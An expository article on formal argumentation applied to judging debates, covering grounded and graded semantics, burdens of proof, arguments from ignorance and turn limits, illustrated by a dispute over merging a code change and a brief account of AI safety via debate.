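# Burden of proof and unanswered arguments in the formal judging of debates

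## How a graph of arguments produces a verdict

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies reasoning with conflicting arguments. Its practitioners represent a dispute as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows, and then compute which arguments a reasonable judge may accept. Lawyers have long worked on a related problem with rules on the burden of proof, which determine who must raise an issue, who must support it with evidence, and who loses if the judge remains in doubt. Both approaches apply to debates judged by formal rules. In such a debate, an argument may stand because it is good or because the other side never replied to it, and a computation on the graph alone gives the same result in both cases.

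Most later work builds on the graph model in Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and he opened with a mock quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that his government cannot negotiate with A's because A's does not recognise it. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. Neither can now claim victory without hurting his own position. I then adds that A's government is terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, I wins.

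To explain why, Dung reduced the quarrel to its arguments and the attacks between them. He defined an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), a set of arguments AR and a record of which argument attacks which. The quarrel becomes three arguments, i₁, a and i₂, where i₁ and a attack each other and i₂ attacks a. The framework leaves out the wording, the speakers and any measure of how convincing each argument is. Many later systems add a measure of strength back, compare the two arguments in a conflict, and call an attack that succeeds after the comparison a "defeat". The bare framework has no strengths to compare, so every attack counts as a defeat.

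In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin treat this as the second of three steps: someone builds the graph from a body of information, a rule selects the acceptable arguments, and someone reads off the conclusions those arguments support. They warn against treating the selection rule as a complete model of argumentation, which matters a good deal when the body of information is a debate.

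### From attacks to labels

The selection rule rests on the idea of defence. A set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. Write F(S) for everything that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S, and in a finite graph one finds it by starting with nothing and applying F over and over:

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = F(Eₖ), until the set stops changing.

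In the quarrel, the empty set defends only i₂, because i₂ is the only argument without an attacker. The set {i₂} also defends i₁, because i₂ attacks a, the only attacker of i₁. Applying F again adds nothing, so both of I's arguments are accepted and A's is rejected. Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), so the sets never shrink as F is reapplied, and every graph has exactly one grounded extension.

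The same result is easier to follow as a labelling. *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) labels each argument *in*, *out* or *undecided*. An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are *out*, and *out* if and only if at least one of its attackers is *in*. Any other argument is *undecided*. To compute the grounded labelling, one labels every unattacked argument *in* and every argument that those attack *out*. One then labels *in* any argument whose attackers are now all *out*, and repeats the process until a pass changes nothing. Any argument still without a label is *undecided*. Several labellings may satisfy these conditions for the same graph. Grounded semantics picks the one with the fewest arguments *in* and the most *undecided*, which makes it the most cautious of the standard rules.

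An unattacked argument is therefore always in. An argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out, and an argument with no attackers meets this condition trivially. Nobody has to examine the argument, and nobody may leave it undecided.

Baroni and colleagues describe a weaker rule, admissibility, which requires a reason for every "in" and every "out" but lets the judge abstain on any argument. Labelling the whole graph undecided would satisfy it. They call that excessively cautious where an argument has no attackers, and most people would agree if the graph contained every objection there is. Grounded semantics removes the freedom to abstain and builds on the unattacked arguments, so every other argument it accepts is defended by one of them, directly or through a chain.

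Where a graph has no unattacked arguments, grounded semantics accepts nothing. A retrospective that adds "25 years later" to Dung's title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives an example about vaccination. One argument recommends vaccination programmes because they save lives, and another opposes them because independent sources report serious side effects. Major medical organisations call those sources unreliable for want of evidence, and the sources call the organisations unreliable because of conflicts of interest. The two arguments in each pair attack each other, and the organisations' argument also attacks the one about side effects. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The charge about conflicts of interest has this effect regardless of its quality. Without it, the organisations' argument is accepted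 and the argument about side effects is rejected, so the case for vaccination is accepted too.

### A debate about a code change

Suppose two sides argue before a judge about whether a change to a program is safe to merge into the version everybody uses. Side A says it is safe, and side B disputes this. In their exchange about the tests, each argument attacks the one before it. Their exchange about stress runs, which are trials of the program under heavy load, consists of two arguments that attack each other.

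| Argument | Content | Attacker | Grounded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All tests pass. | B1 | out |
| B1 | The tests never exercise concurrent writes (two processes writing to the same data at once). | A2 | in |
| A2 | A lock prevents such writes. | B2 | out |
| B2 | The program releases the lock too early. | none | in |
| A3 | One stress run found no fault. | B3 | undecided |
| B3 | Another stress run found a fault. | A3 | undecided |

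The labelling starts at B2, the only unattacked argument in the table. B2 is in, so A2 is out. A2 was the only attacker of B1, so B1 is in again, a recovery known in the literature as reinstatement. With B1 in, A1 is out, and a third pass changes nothing. The status of A1, the argument from the tests, therefore depends on B2, which is three attacks away and does not refer to the tests.

The choice of a cautious rule makes no difference in this exchange. Dung proved that if a framework contains no infinite chain of attacks, the main semantics all give the same single answer. A finite graph can contain such a chain only if it has a cycle, and a debate in which every statement attacks only earlier statements has no cycles. A judge who disagrees with the result in the table would therefore have to dispute the graph rather than the use of grounded semantics.

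The stress runs do form a cycle. A3 and B3 are both attacked, so the procedure has nowhere to start and leaves both undecided. The textbook example has the same structure, with one argument that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and another that he is not because he is a Republican. Preferred semantics, a bolder rule, allows two outcomes, accepting A3 and rejecting B3 or the reverse, but does not choose between them.

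Caminada also describes grounded semantics as a game. A proponent states an argument, an opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks that reply, and so on, but the proponent may never repeat a move. In the deadlock, if the proponent opens with A3 and the opponent answers B3, the proponent's only possible reply is A3 again, which the rules forbid. In a finite graph, an argument is in exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a successful reply to every attack the opponent could choose. The game looks like a debate, but its result depends on all the moves open to the players, including those an actual opponent would overlook.

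A judge with a reason to trust one stress run over the other could break the tie. Legal scholars who work with these models represent such preferences through a relation called defeat. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* says that an argument defeats its rival, and is not defeated in return, if the judge has sufficient reason to prefer it. Without such a reason, the two arguments defeat each other. If the run behind B3 lasted ten times as long as the one behind A3, B3 might well end up in and A3 out.

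Conventions differ on how to draw the attacks when two arguments are tied. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) applies grounded semantics to pieces of evidence that a language model has retrieved. When two pieces contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and if the scores are equal, neither attacks. A language model still makes the final decision, given the scores and the evidence. Under this rule, two equally credible stress runs that contradict each other would both be unattacked, so both would be accepted. If each attacked the other instead, both would be undecided.

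### Justified, defensible, overruled

Prakken and Sartor translate the three results into terms closer to those of a court. An argument is justified (in) if it survives all its conflicts, overruled (out) if a justified argument attacks it, and defensible (undecided) if it is caught in a conflict that nobody can resolve. They then apply the same terms to claims. A claim is justified if at least one argument for it is justified, overruled if all the arguments for it are overruled, and defensible if it has a defensible argument but no justified one. A rational adjudicator is convinced that a justified claim is true and that an overruled claim is false, but is not convinced either way about a defensible claim.

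In the merge example, two arguments support the claim that the change is safe. A1 is out and A3 is undecided, so the claim is defensible. The graph cannot settle more than that, so which side loses depends on the burden of persuasion.

If nobody had mentioned the stress runs, A1 would be the only argument for safety, and the claim would be overruled. The translation above seems too strong for this case, because it implies that the judge should be convinced the change is unsafe. B1 removes a reason for thinking the change safe, since tests that skip concurrent writes don't show that such writes are safe, but it gives no reason to think the change dangerous. Prakken and Sartor distinguish rebutting attacks, which support the opposite conclusion, from undercutting attacks, which only break the link between a reason and its conclusion. Their gloss on "overruled" fits rebutting attacks much better.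 When an undercut argument like A1 is "out", the judge should stop relying on it, but whether the merge is unsafe remains open.

Saying that an argument labelled "in" has convinced someone may also overstate what the label means. The retrospective on Dung's paper distinguishes what people accept, given the arguments and attacks before them, from what they believe. For example, a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it. If nobody has tested an argument, it is probably safer to read "in" as accepted than as believed.

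### Debate between AI systems, and the arguments nobody stated

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system does best by maximising its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints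 far too big to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree, and Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree.

Their judge does not draw a graph or compute labels, and might simply be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Still, the holiday debate has the same structure as the dispute over the lock. Bob's point about the expedited service attacks the objection about the passport and so reinstates Bali. If Alice adds nothing, a grounded labelling would accept Bali.

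Whether that labelling can be trusted depends on which arguments the graph contains. Dung's theory takes the set of arguments as given and complete before the labelling begins. Prakken and Sartor explain that this set includes every argument that one can construct from a given pool of information, and that the players in the test game may not add to the pool. In real procedures, by contrast, the parties submit claims and evidence in stages, so a label computed at one stage may change at the next. A debate record contains only the arguments that somebody stated, which may be a small part of those available.

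B2, the argument that the program releases the lock too early, has no attacker. In a graph of all available arguments, this would mean that nothing in the available information counts against B2. In a graph of the debate record, it means only that side A stated no reply. Suppose the program's logs show that every write finishes before the lock opens, and side A had access to the logs but never mentioned them. Adding that argument to the graph, unattacked, flips all four labels in the exchange about the tests: B2 is out, A2 is in, B1 is out, and A1, the argument that all tests pass, is in. Without it, A1 remains out. The procedure is correct in both cases, and the labels differ because the graphs differ.

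According to Irving and colleagues, the two graphs should lead to the same winner when both debaters play as well as possible. A debater resigns after seeing no further statement that could change the judge's mind, so the judge can infer something about the rest of the tree from a missing reply. But B2 also goes unattacked if the debater overlooked the logs or had no turn left to cite them.

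## What an unanswered argument is worth

Nobody answered B2, the argument that the program releases its lock too early, so grounded semantics accepts it outright. This is generous, since nobody has tested the argument. A judge who wants to give B2 less credit can replace the labels with scores that represent degrees of acceptance. Alternatively, the judge can treat the missing reply as evidence and ask how likely it is that nobody would have replied if B2 were false.

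### Scores instead of labels

Graded semantics give each argument a number or a rank. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2013), in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, motivate this approach with an exchange between two doctors. One recommends surgery because the patient has cancer, and the other replies that surgery has a low chance of helping. Under Dung's rules, the reply eliminates the recommendation if it goes unanswered. Amgoud and Ben-Naim think it should only weaken the recommendation, since a doctor might still operate when the chance of success is small. They also want several attacks to weaken an argument more than one attack would, whereas under grounded semantics further attacks make no difference once one has succeeded.

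A simple formula of this kind is the categoriser, or h-categoriser, which Besnard and Hunter introduced in 2001. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, compare it with five other ranking methods. It sets the strength of an argument a to

Cat(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of Cat(b) over all attackers b of a).

An argument without attackers scores 1, and more attackers, or stronger ones, bring the score closer to 0. The table below applies the formula to the exchange about the tests, one reply at a time. The last row adds the argument from the program's logs, which side A could have made against B2 but did not.

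| Latest argument | Score of A1 | Score of B1 | Grounded label of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (all tests pass) | 1 | – | in |
| B1 (no test covers concurrent writes) | 0.5 | 1 | out |
| A2 (a lock prevents them) | 0.667 | 0.5 | in |
| B2 (the lock opens too early) | 0.6 | 0.667 | out |
| The logs (every write finishes first) | 0.625 | 0.6 | in |

The label flips with every reply, but the score of A1 changes less each time, by 0.5, then 0.167, 0.067 and 0.025. If the exchange went on forever, the score would approach 0.618. The formula gives the same score to each of the two stress-run arguments that attack each other. By this measure, side A lost very little by leaving B2 unanswered.

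Whether that helps side A depends on how the judge uses the scores. If the judge asks only whether A1 outranks B1, the answer changes with every reply, just as the label does. Side B leads by 0.067 after B2, and side A would have led by 0.025 with the logs. Amgoud and Ben-Naim hold that degrees of acceptability make sense only in comparison with each other, which favours comparing only their ranks. So the scores reduce the influence of the last reply only if the judge attaches some meaning to their size.

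All six ranking methods that Bonzon and colleagues compare rank an unanswered argument, meaning one with no attackers, strictly above any argument that has an attacker. This property is called void precedence. Grounded semantics lacks it and gives B1 and B2 the same label, whereas the categoriser gives B2 a score of 1 and B1 a score of 0.667 before anyone cites the logs.

Bonzon and colleagues regard unattacked arguments as obviously the best in a graph, since a ranking method uses only the attacks. This seems right for a graph of all available arguments, but much less so for a debate record. Surviving an objection is usually some evidence that an argument is sound, and an argument that drew no objection lacks that evidence.

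Counting attackers can also rank a defender who answered every objection below one who answered none. Suppose an opponent raises three objections to a claim, and its defender refutes each of them with an argument that nobody answers. Each objection scores 0.5, so the claim scores 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. A claim with a single unanswered objection scores 0.5. Grounded semantics gives the more sensible result, accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. Bonzon and colleagues define a property that rules out such reversals, but only two of the six methods have it, and the categoriser is not one of them.

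Amgoud and Ben-Naim defend counting with an example that also shows how a debater could exploit it. A seller argues that a car must be powerful because Peugeot made it. The buyer hears that Peugeot engines break down before 300,000 km, that the airbags are unreliable and that spare parts are expensive, and trusts the seller's argument less each time. But the airbags and the price of parts don't affect the car's power. If the seller answers none of the objections, the categoriser scores the argument 0.5 with the engine objection alone, and 0.25 if someone also draws the other two as attacks.

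Amgoud and Ben-Naim call one of their proposed methods "burden-based semantics". The name is misleading in a discussion of burden of proof, because "burden" here means the weight of the attacks on an argument and involves no duty to prove anything and no standard of proof. Every argument starts with a burden number of 1. At each later step, its number is 1 plus the sum of the reciprocals of its attackers' burden numbers at the previous step. If a attacks b and b attacks c, the numbers for a, b and c settle at 1, 2 and 1.5, and lower is better. These are the reciprocals of the categoriser scores, but the two methods can rank arguments differently because Amgoud and Ben-Naim compare the burden numbers step by step, and the first step just counts attackers.

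### Who sets the starting score

Other graded methods give an argument a starting score, also called a base score, before anyone considers the attacks. The best known is probably DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed to help people choose between options. It allows arguments to support each other as well as attack. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the formulas in full. If the attackers of an argument have strengths x₁, …, xₖ, their combined force is

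v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ),

or 0 if there are none. The supporters combine in the same way into v⁺. Writing τ for the starting score, the final strength is

τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters, and

τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if the supporters are stronger.

An argument with neither attackers nor supporters keeps its starting score, τ. If every argument in the exchange about the tests starts at 0.5, B2 stays at 0.5, A2 falls to 0.25, B1 ends at 0.375 and A1 at 0.31. If the judge finds B2 persuasive and starts it at 0.9, A1 drops to 0.26. If the judge starts B2 at 0.1, A1 rises to 0.36. At a starting score of 0, B2 has no effect, so side A could safely ignore it.

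If every argument starts at 1, B2 and B1 score 1 and A2 and A1 score 0, which are the grounded labels. The same holds for any graph that contains only attacks and no cycles. In such graphs, grounded semantics amounts to DF-QuAD with every argument presumed fully convincing until someone attacks it. A lower starting score weakens that presumption, but the judge still has to presume something about an unanswered argument.

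The choice of starting scores can decide the outcome. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, describe a robot that feeds a person who cannot eat alone and must choose between a slow pace and a fast one. With every argument about the choice at 0.5, slow ends at 0.5 and fast at 0.505, so the robot goes fast. If the user ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, and the starting scores reflect this, slow ends at 0.54 and fast at 0.45. The arguments, attacks and supports are the same in both cases. (Civit and colleagues computed these figures with a different graded formula, the Quadratic Energy model.)

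Civit and colleagues note that choosing starting scores often takes expertise, and they propose deriving the scores from a user's ranking of the arguments instead. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni compare their own approach with one that derives the scores from votes for and against each argument. A debate has no such ranking or vote unless someone organises one, and either method lets the people who rank or vote decide part of the verdict.

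Many researchers give every argument a starting score of 0.5. Rago, Čyras and Toni build that value into their version of the formula, so nobody has to supply a score. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) used it to produce a reference ranking of the arguments in existing debates, because the data contained no starting scores. They describe the value as neutral but list its use as a limitation, since real arguments differ in initial strength. They suggest that language models might estimate the scores in future.

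A uniform starting score of 0.5 is less neutral than it sounds, because every new argument gets that strength however bad it is. Under DF-QuAD, one unanswered objection with a strength of 0.5 reduces a claim's score from 0.5 to 0.25, a second reduces it to 0.125 and a third to about 0.06. A bad objection also never hurts the side that makes it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) proves that adding an argument against a claim never raises the claim's final score under DF-QuAD. It also proves that raising the starting score of an argument against the claim never raises the claim's score, and that raising the starting score of an argument for it never lowers it. The losing side can therefore at least point to the score it disagrees with and predict which way a correction would move the result.

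Under the older QuAD formula, which Sanayei and colleagues used, an unanswered objection can lower a claim's score even when the objection is worthless. The formula computes one score from the attackers and another from the supporters and, if an argument has both, takes the average. A claim that starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.5 scores 0.75. If an opponent adds an objection of strength 0, the claim falls to 0.625. DF-QuAD leaves it at 0.75, and is called "discontinuity-free" because it avoids this kind of jump.

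### Silence as evidence

A judge who knows something about side A may be able to improve on any of these scores. If side A had studied the logs closely and still offered no reply, B2 is probably true, but the judge can infer much less from its silence if it had never opened them.

Inferring that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false is an argument from ignorance. Textbooks since John Locke have classed it as a fallacy, but Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. A plumber who pressure-tests a pipe and finds no leak has a good reason to think the pipe is sound, but not having found a leak is no reason to think so if nobody has examined the pipe.

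Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explain the difference in terms of probability. They treat some versions of the argument as ordinary inductive reasoning, and the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, add that the bad examples have the same form as widely accepted arguments, so their content must be what makes them bad. A judge therefore has to assess an inference from silence by looking at the particular case, not at the argument's form.

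Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, argue that one cannot tell whether an argument from ignorance is fallacious without knowing what the discussion was meant to settle and who had the burden of proof. They discuss the legal scholar Gaskins, who thought public debate was deteriorating through arguments of the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Allen replied that such arguments are legitimate in a trial because a court must reach a decision even when knowledge is uncertain. Hahn and Oaksford objected that scholars had been too quick to apply legal burdens of proof to ordinary conversation.

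A judge can accept much of both accounts because they concern different questions. The Bayesian account is about what the judge should believe after a silence, while Walton and Macagno discuss what the judge may treat as settled for the purposes of the discussion. A rule may require a judge to treat an unanswered claim as conceded even if the silence is no evidence that the claim is true.

### The formula

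The Bayesian account needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the judge sees whether anyone replies. Let d be the probability that the opponent states a refutation if the claim is false, and f the probability that the opponent states an apparent refutation if the claim is true. Silence then has probability 1 − f if the claim is true and 1 − d if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

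P(true given silence) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The odds version is easier to use. Silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − d). With f = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the factor is 9, so even odds become nine to one. The table shows the resulting probabilities for an evenly balanced claim and an implausible one, with f = 0.1 throughout.

| d | Claim starts at p = 0.5 | Claim starts at p = 0.1 |
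|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the last row, d equals f. The opponent is as likely to object to a true claim as to a false one, so silence doesn't change the claim's probability. If d were lower than f, silence would lower that probability. This could happen in a field where false claims tend to be obscure and hard to rebut, while true ones attract familiar objections.

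The first row shows that silence from a good opponent raises an implausible claim only to even odds. The result is very sensitive to d when d is close to 1. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by another factor of ten and takes the balanced claim from 0.90 to 0.99.

At d = 1, silence proves the claim, whatever the other two numbers are (unless p is 0 or f is 1). Logicians make this assumption in some systems of default reasoning. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes it as the closed world assumption, under which one concludes that a statement is false if no proof of it turns up, because a proof would have turned up if there were one. This is sensible for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed almost certainly doesn't run, but the assumption would hold in a debate only if the opponent never missed a refutation.

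One can compare this with the scoring methods by treating their scores loosely as probabilities, although they are not probabilities. Grounded semantics and the categoriser give an unanswered argument the maximum score, as if d were 1. DF-QuAD leaves it at its starting score, as if d equalled f. Most real opponents presumably fall between these cases, and neither treatment accounts for how careful the opponent is.

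### What the judge must know about the debaters

To use the formula, the judge must estimate d for this opponent and this claim. A false claim draws a refutation only if one exists that the opponent could find, the opponent finds it, and the opponent then states it, which takes both a turn and a motive. If each of these steps has a 90% chance given the ones before, d is only 0.73, and silence raises the probability that an evenly balanced claim is true to 0.77 rather than 0.90. A vague claim has a low d even against an excellent opponent, because it contains little to refute.

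Estimating f is difficult because debaters argue to win. In a zero-sum debate, an objection that misleads the judge helps the side that makes it as much as a sound one does, so true claims will attract objections too. Even when a debater attacks almost everything, silence can still be informative. With f = 0.9 and d = 0.99, it raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.91. But this depends on a difference of nine percentage points between two high rates, which a judge would struggle to observe. If both rates are really 0.95, silence provides no evidence either way.

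Judges will often be unsure how good a debater is. Suppose a debater is equally likely to be strong, with d = 0.9, or weak, with d = 0.3, and that f is 0.1 in both cases. The judge should use the average, d = 0.6, so an evenly balanced claim that the debater leaves unanswered rises in probability from 0.5 to 0.69. If the same debater also leaves a second, unrelated and evenly balanced claim unanswered, the probability of the first claim falls to 0.66, because weak debaters are silent more often and the second silence makes it likelier that this debater is weak. A long list of unanswered claims may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears, and a judge who multiplies the odds for each claim as if the silences were independent will become far too confident.

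A weak reply raises a related problem because it can strengthen the argument it is meant to answer. Hahn and co-authors studied being "damned by faint praise", where weak positive information makes people think less of something, such as a job reference that mentions only the candidate's punctuality. Their model combines Bayes' theorem with epistemic closure, roughly the assumption that the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, and predicts when the effect occurs. Suppose side A had answered B2 by saying only that an experienced engineer wrote the lock. A judge who assumes that side A would have cited the logs if they helped should now be more confident that the lock opens too early. In a graph, however, the reply counts as an attack on B2. Grounded semantics would reject B2 because of it, and every graded method above would lower B2's score unless the reply started with a score of zero.

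A judge could estimate d and f by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often true and false claims go unanswered. The estimates would apply only to similar debaters under similar rules, since a debater with one turn left may answer one claim and leave four others unanswered.

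## Turn limits, the last word and replies that were never made

A debater who runs out of turns leaves arguments unanswered whether they are strong or weak. In the simplest kind of debate, where each argument attacks the one before it, the turn limit alone determines the grounded labelling.

### Parity

In a chain of n arguments X₁, …, Xₙ, where each argument after the first attacks only the one just before it, X₁ is in if and only if n is odd.

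The proof works backwards from the end of the chain. Nothing attacks Xₙ, so Xₙ is in and Xₙ₋₁ is out. The only attacker of Xₙ₋₂ is then out, so Xₙ₋₂ is in, and the labels keep alternating. An argument is in exactly when it is an even number of steps from the end. X₁ is n − 1 steps from the end, so it is in exactly when n is odd.

When two sides take turns in a chain of arguments, the arguments that are in are exactly those of the side that spoke last, so that side wins however long the chain is. The second speaker therefore wins if both sides get the same number of turns, even though that rule looks fair. If the opening speaker gets an extra closing turn, the opening speaker wins instead. The table shows the result of the exchange about the tests if the debate stops after each turn.

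| Last argument before the limit | Last speaker | Arguments that are in | Verdict on A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (all tests pass) | A | A1 | in |
| B1 (no test covers concurrent writes) | B | B1 | out |
| A2 (a lock prevents them) | A | A1, A2 | in |
| B2 (the lock opens too early) | B | B1, B2 | out |
| The logs (every write finishes first) | A | A1, A2, the logs | in |

The program is the same in every row. With a limit of four turns, side A loses even if it has the logs ready.

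The result assumes that each side always has a reply. A side without one would have to pass, and it would then lose because it had no answer, which is a better reason than the turn limit. But Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, points out that debaters rarely run out of replies. They can consult databases, ask other people or make new observations, and a debater who only wants to delay can challenge the premises of the opponent's last argument. If the rules accept any such reply as an attack, the turn limit determines the winner.

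### Branching debates and partial readings

Most debates branch, because an argument can receive several replies, and some replies support the argument instead of attacking it. Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Who has the last word?*, extended the parity result to debates of this kind. Let q be the probability that a reply is supportive, and let P(k) be the probability that an argument receives k replies. Write pₕ for the probability that an argument at level h, which is h replies away from the opening claim, is in. In their model an argument is in only if all its supporters are in and all its attackers are out, so

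pₕ = Σₖ P(k) × [q pₕ₊₁ + (1 − q)(1 − pₕ₊₁)]ᵏ.

At the deepest level nobody has replied, so the probability there is 1. The expression in square brackets equals (1 − q) + (2q − 1)pₕ₊₁. If q is below ½, a high probability at one level makes the probability at the level above it low, and the values alternate as they do in a chain. If q is above ½, the probability rises steadily with distance from the opening claim. If q is exactly ½, the probability is the same at every level except the deepest.

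Branching weakens the effect of parity without removing it. Suppose every reply is an attack and the number of replies to each claim follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. The formula then reduces to pₕ = exp(−2pₕ₊₁). The first five probabilities, from the deepest level up, are 1, 0.14, 0.76, 0.22 and 0.65. An opening claim is in with probability 0.31 if the debate is seven levels deep and 0.53 if it is eight, so one more round of replies still makes a large difference.

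Boschi and colleagues also labelled 1,511 discussion trees from Kialo, a moderated debating website whose users mark every reply as for or against the argument it answers. The median tree had 68 arguments. At each level, the share of arguments labelled "in" closely followed the share that nobody had answered. The researchers then left unanswered arguments out of the count of winners, reasoning that an argument somebody has evaluated may deserve more weight, but still let them affect the labels of other arguments. In the most hostile debates, where under 30% of replies were supportive, the alternating pattern became clear only after this change. A judge who declines to count an unanswered argument as a winner therefore does little to reduce its influence if it can still defeat other arguments.

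A reader who stops partway through a debate is in much the same position as a judge who reaches a turn limit. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* measured how far such a reader's view differs from the result of the whole debate, using 4,365 Kialo trees with at least ten arguments each. After every comment, the procedure labels the arguments read so far and compares those that are in with those that are in at the end of the debate. It scores the match with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of arguments in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If the exchange about the tests ends with the logs, the scores after its five turns are 0.33, 0, 0.67, 0 and 1. The score is 0 after B1 and B2 because none of the arguments that are in at those points are in at the end.

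If nobody disagreed in a debate, every comment would be a winner and the reader would only be missing the unread ones, so the score averaged over all possible stopping points would be 0.5. The median Kialo debate scored about 0.39 when read from the oldest comment to the newest, 0.43 when read one thread at a time, and 0.45 when the best-rated replies within each thread were also read first. These figures don't show how often a reader accepts an argument that later loses, because unread winners lower the score too. But the shortfall from 0.5 is due to disagreement, and its size depends on the reading order.

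Both Kialo studies count an argument as defeated whenever one of its supporting arguments is defeated. This is harsh, since people often support a good claim with a bad reason, and Boschi and colleagues accept that it may not suit informal discussion. The "whole" debate in either study is only what users had posted when the researchers collected it, so its winners also depend on who had replied by then.

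### Ten objections and three replies

A debater can also exploit a limit by making many arguments at once. Suppose side B makes ten separate arguments against A1 and side A has room for three replies, none of which B answers. Under grounded semantics, three of B's arguments are out and seven are in, so A1 is out. One unanswered objection is enough to defeat A1, so any four objections would defeat it if side A has only three replies. Graded scoring barely helps A1, which ends below 0.002 under DF-QuAD when every starting score is 0.5.

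The formula for silence can estimate how likely the seven unanswered objections are to be true. Suppose, generously to B, that side A can refute every false objection and never appears to refute a true one. If A had unlimited room for replies, any unanswered objection would then have to be true, but A has room for only three, so silence is much weaker evidence. If five of the ten objections are true, A refutes three of the five false ones, and the probability that any given unanswered objection is true rises from 0.5 to 5/7, or about 0.71. If only one of the ten is true, A refutes three of the nine false ones, and the probability rises from 1/10 to 1/7.

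The judge may still worry that one of the seven unanswered objections is sound, since one sound objection might be enough to defeat A1. If each of the ten objections had an independent 10% chance of being true, the probability that at least one was true would be about 65%, which is a real reason for caution about A1. But that probability was the same before A said anything. It barely changes when A refutes three objections and leaves seven, because A would almost certainly have found three false ones to refute in any case. The reason for caution is therefore the content of the objections, and A's silence on seven of them doesn't add to it.

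Side A would probably also choose to answer the objections that the judge seemed most likely to believe, so its silence on the others would mostly reflect its priorities.

### Striking out attacks that fail

A judge can respond to both problems by checking whether each attack succeeds before computing labels. Prakken and Sartor describe such a procedure for legal disputes. During the dispute, the parties don't know how the judge will compare conflicting arguments, so the graph records only which arguments conflict. At the end, the judge may add further arguments. The judge then compares each attack with its target, removes the attacks that fail and everything below them, and labels what remains.

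An attack by the proponent, the side defending the original claim, survives only if the judge has sufficient reason to prefer it to its target. An attack by the opponent also survives if it and its target are evenly matched. A tie therefore counts against the proponent, who in this simple version has the burden of persuasion throughout.

In the merge example, side A is the proponent. Suppose B2, the argument that the lock opens too early, rests on a colleague's memory, while A2 rests on the code. The judge finds that B2 does not defeat A2 and removes B2. A2 is then in, B1 is out and A1 is in, so side B loses despite having had the last word. Suppose instead that the judge considers A2 and B1 evenly matched. A2 fails to defeat B1, and the judge removes A2 along with B2 and any reply to B2. B1 then has no attacker, so A1 is out. The logs would not have helped side A here, because they answer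 B2, which the judge has removed.

The same procedure can deal with a flood of weak objections. If the judge finds all seven unanswered objections too weak to defeat A1, A1 is in even though A had no room to reply to them. This works only if the judge can assess the objections without help. If the question is too hard for the judge, a false objection may well look convincing. B2, for example, would survive the check if it sounded plausible and nobody had mentioned the logs.

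Striking out attacks may also encourage longer debates. Prakken and Sartor require the parties, who cannot predict which counterarguments the judge will accept, to put forward every one they can construct. That is sensible when there is plenty of time, but with a turn limit it rewards the side that can fit the most arguments into its turns.

### Passing the turn to the losing side

Rules about who may speak and what they may say can prevent some problems with unanswered arguments before the judge gets involved. In Prakken's dialogue games of 2005, every move after the first must either attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other player.

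| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why p | Concede p |
| Ask why p | Give an argument for p | Retract p |
| Give an argument | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |

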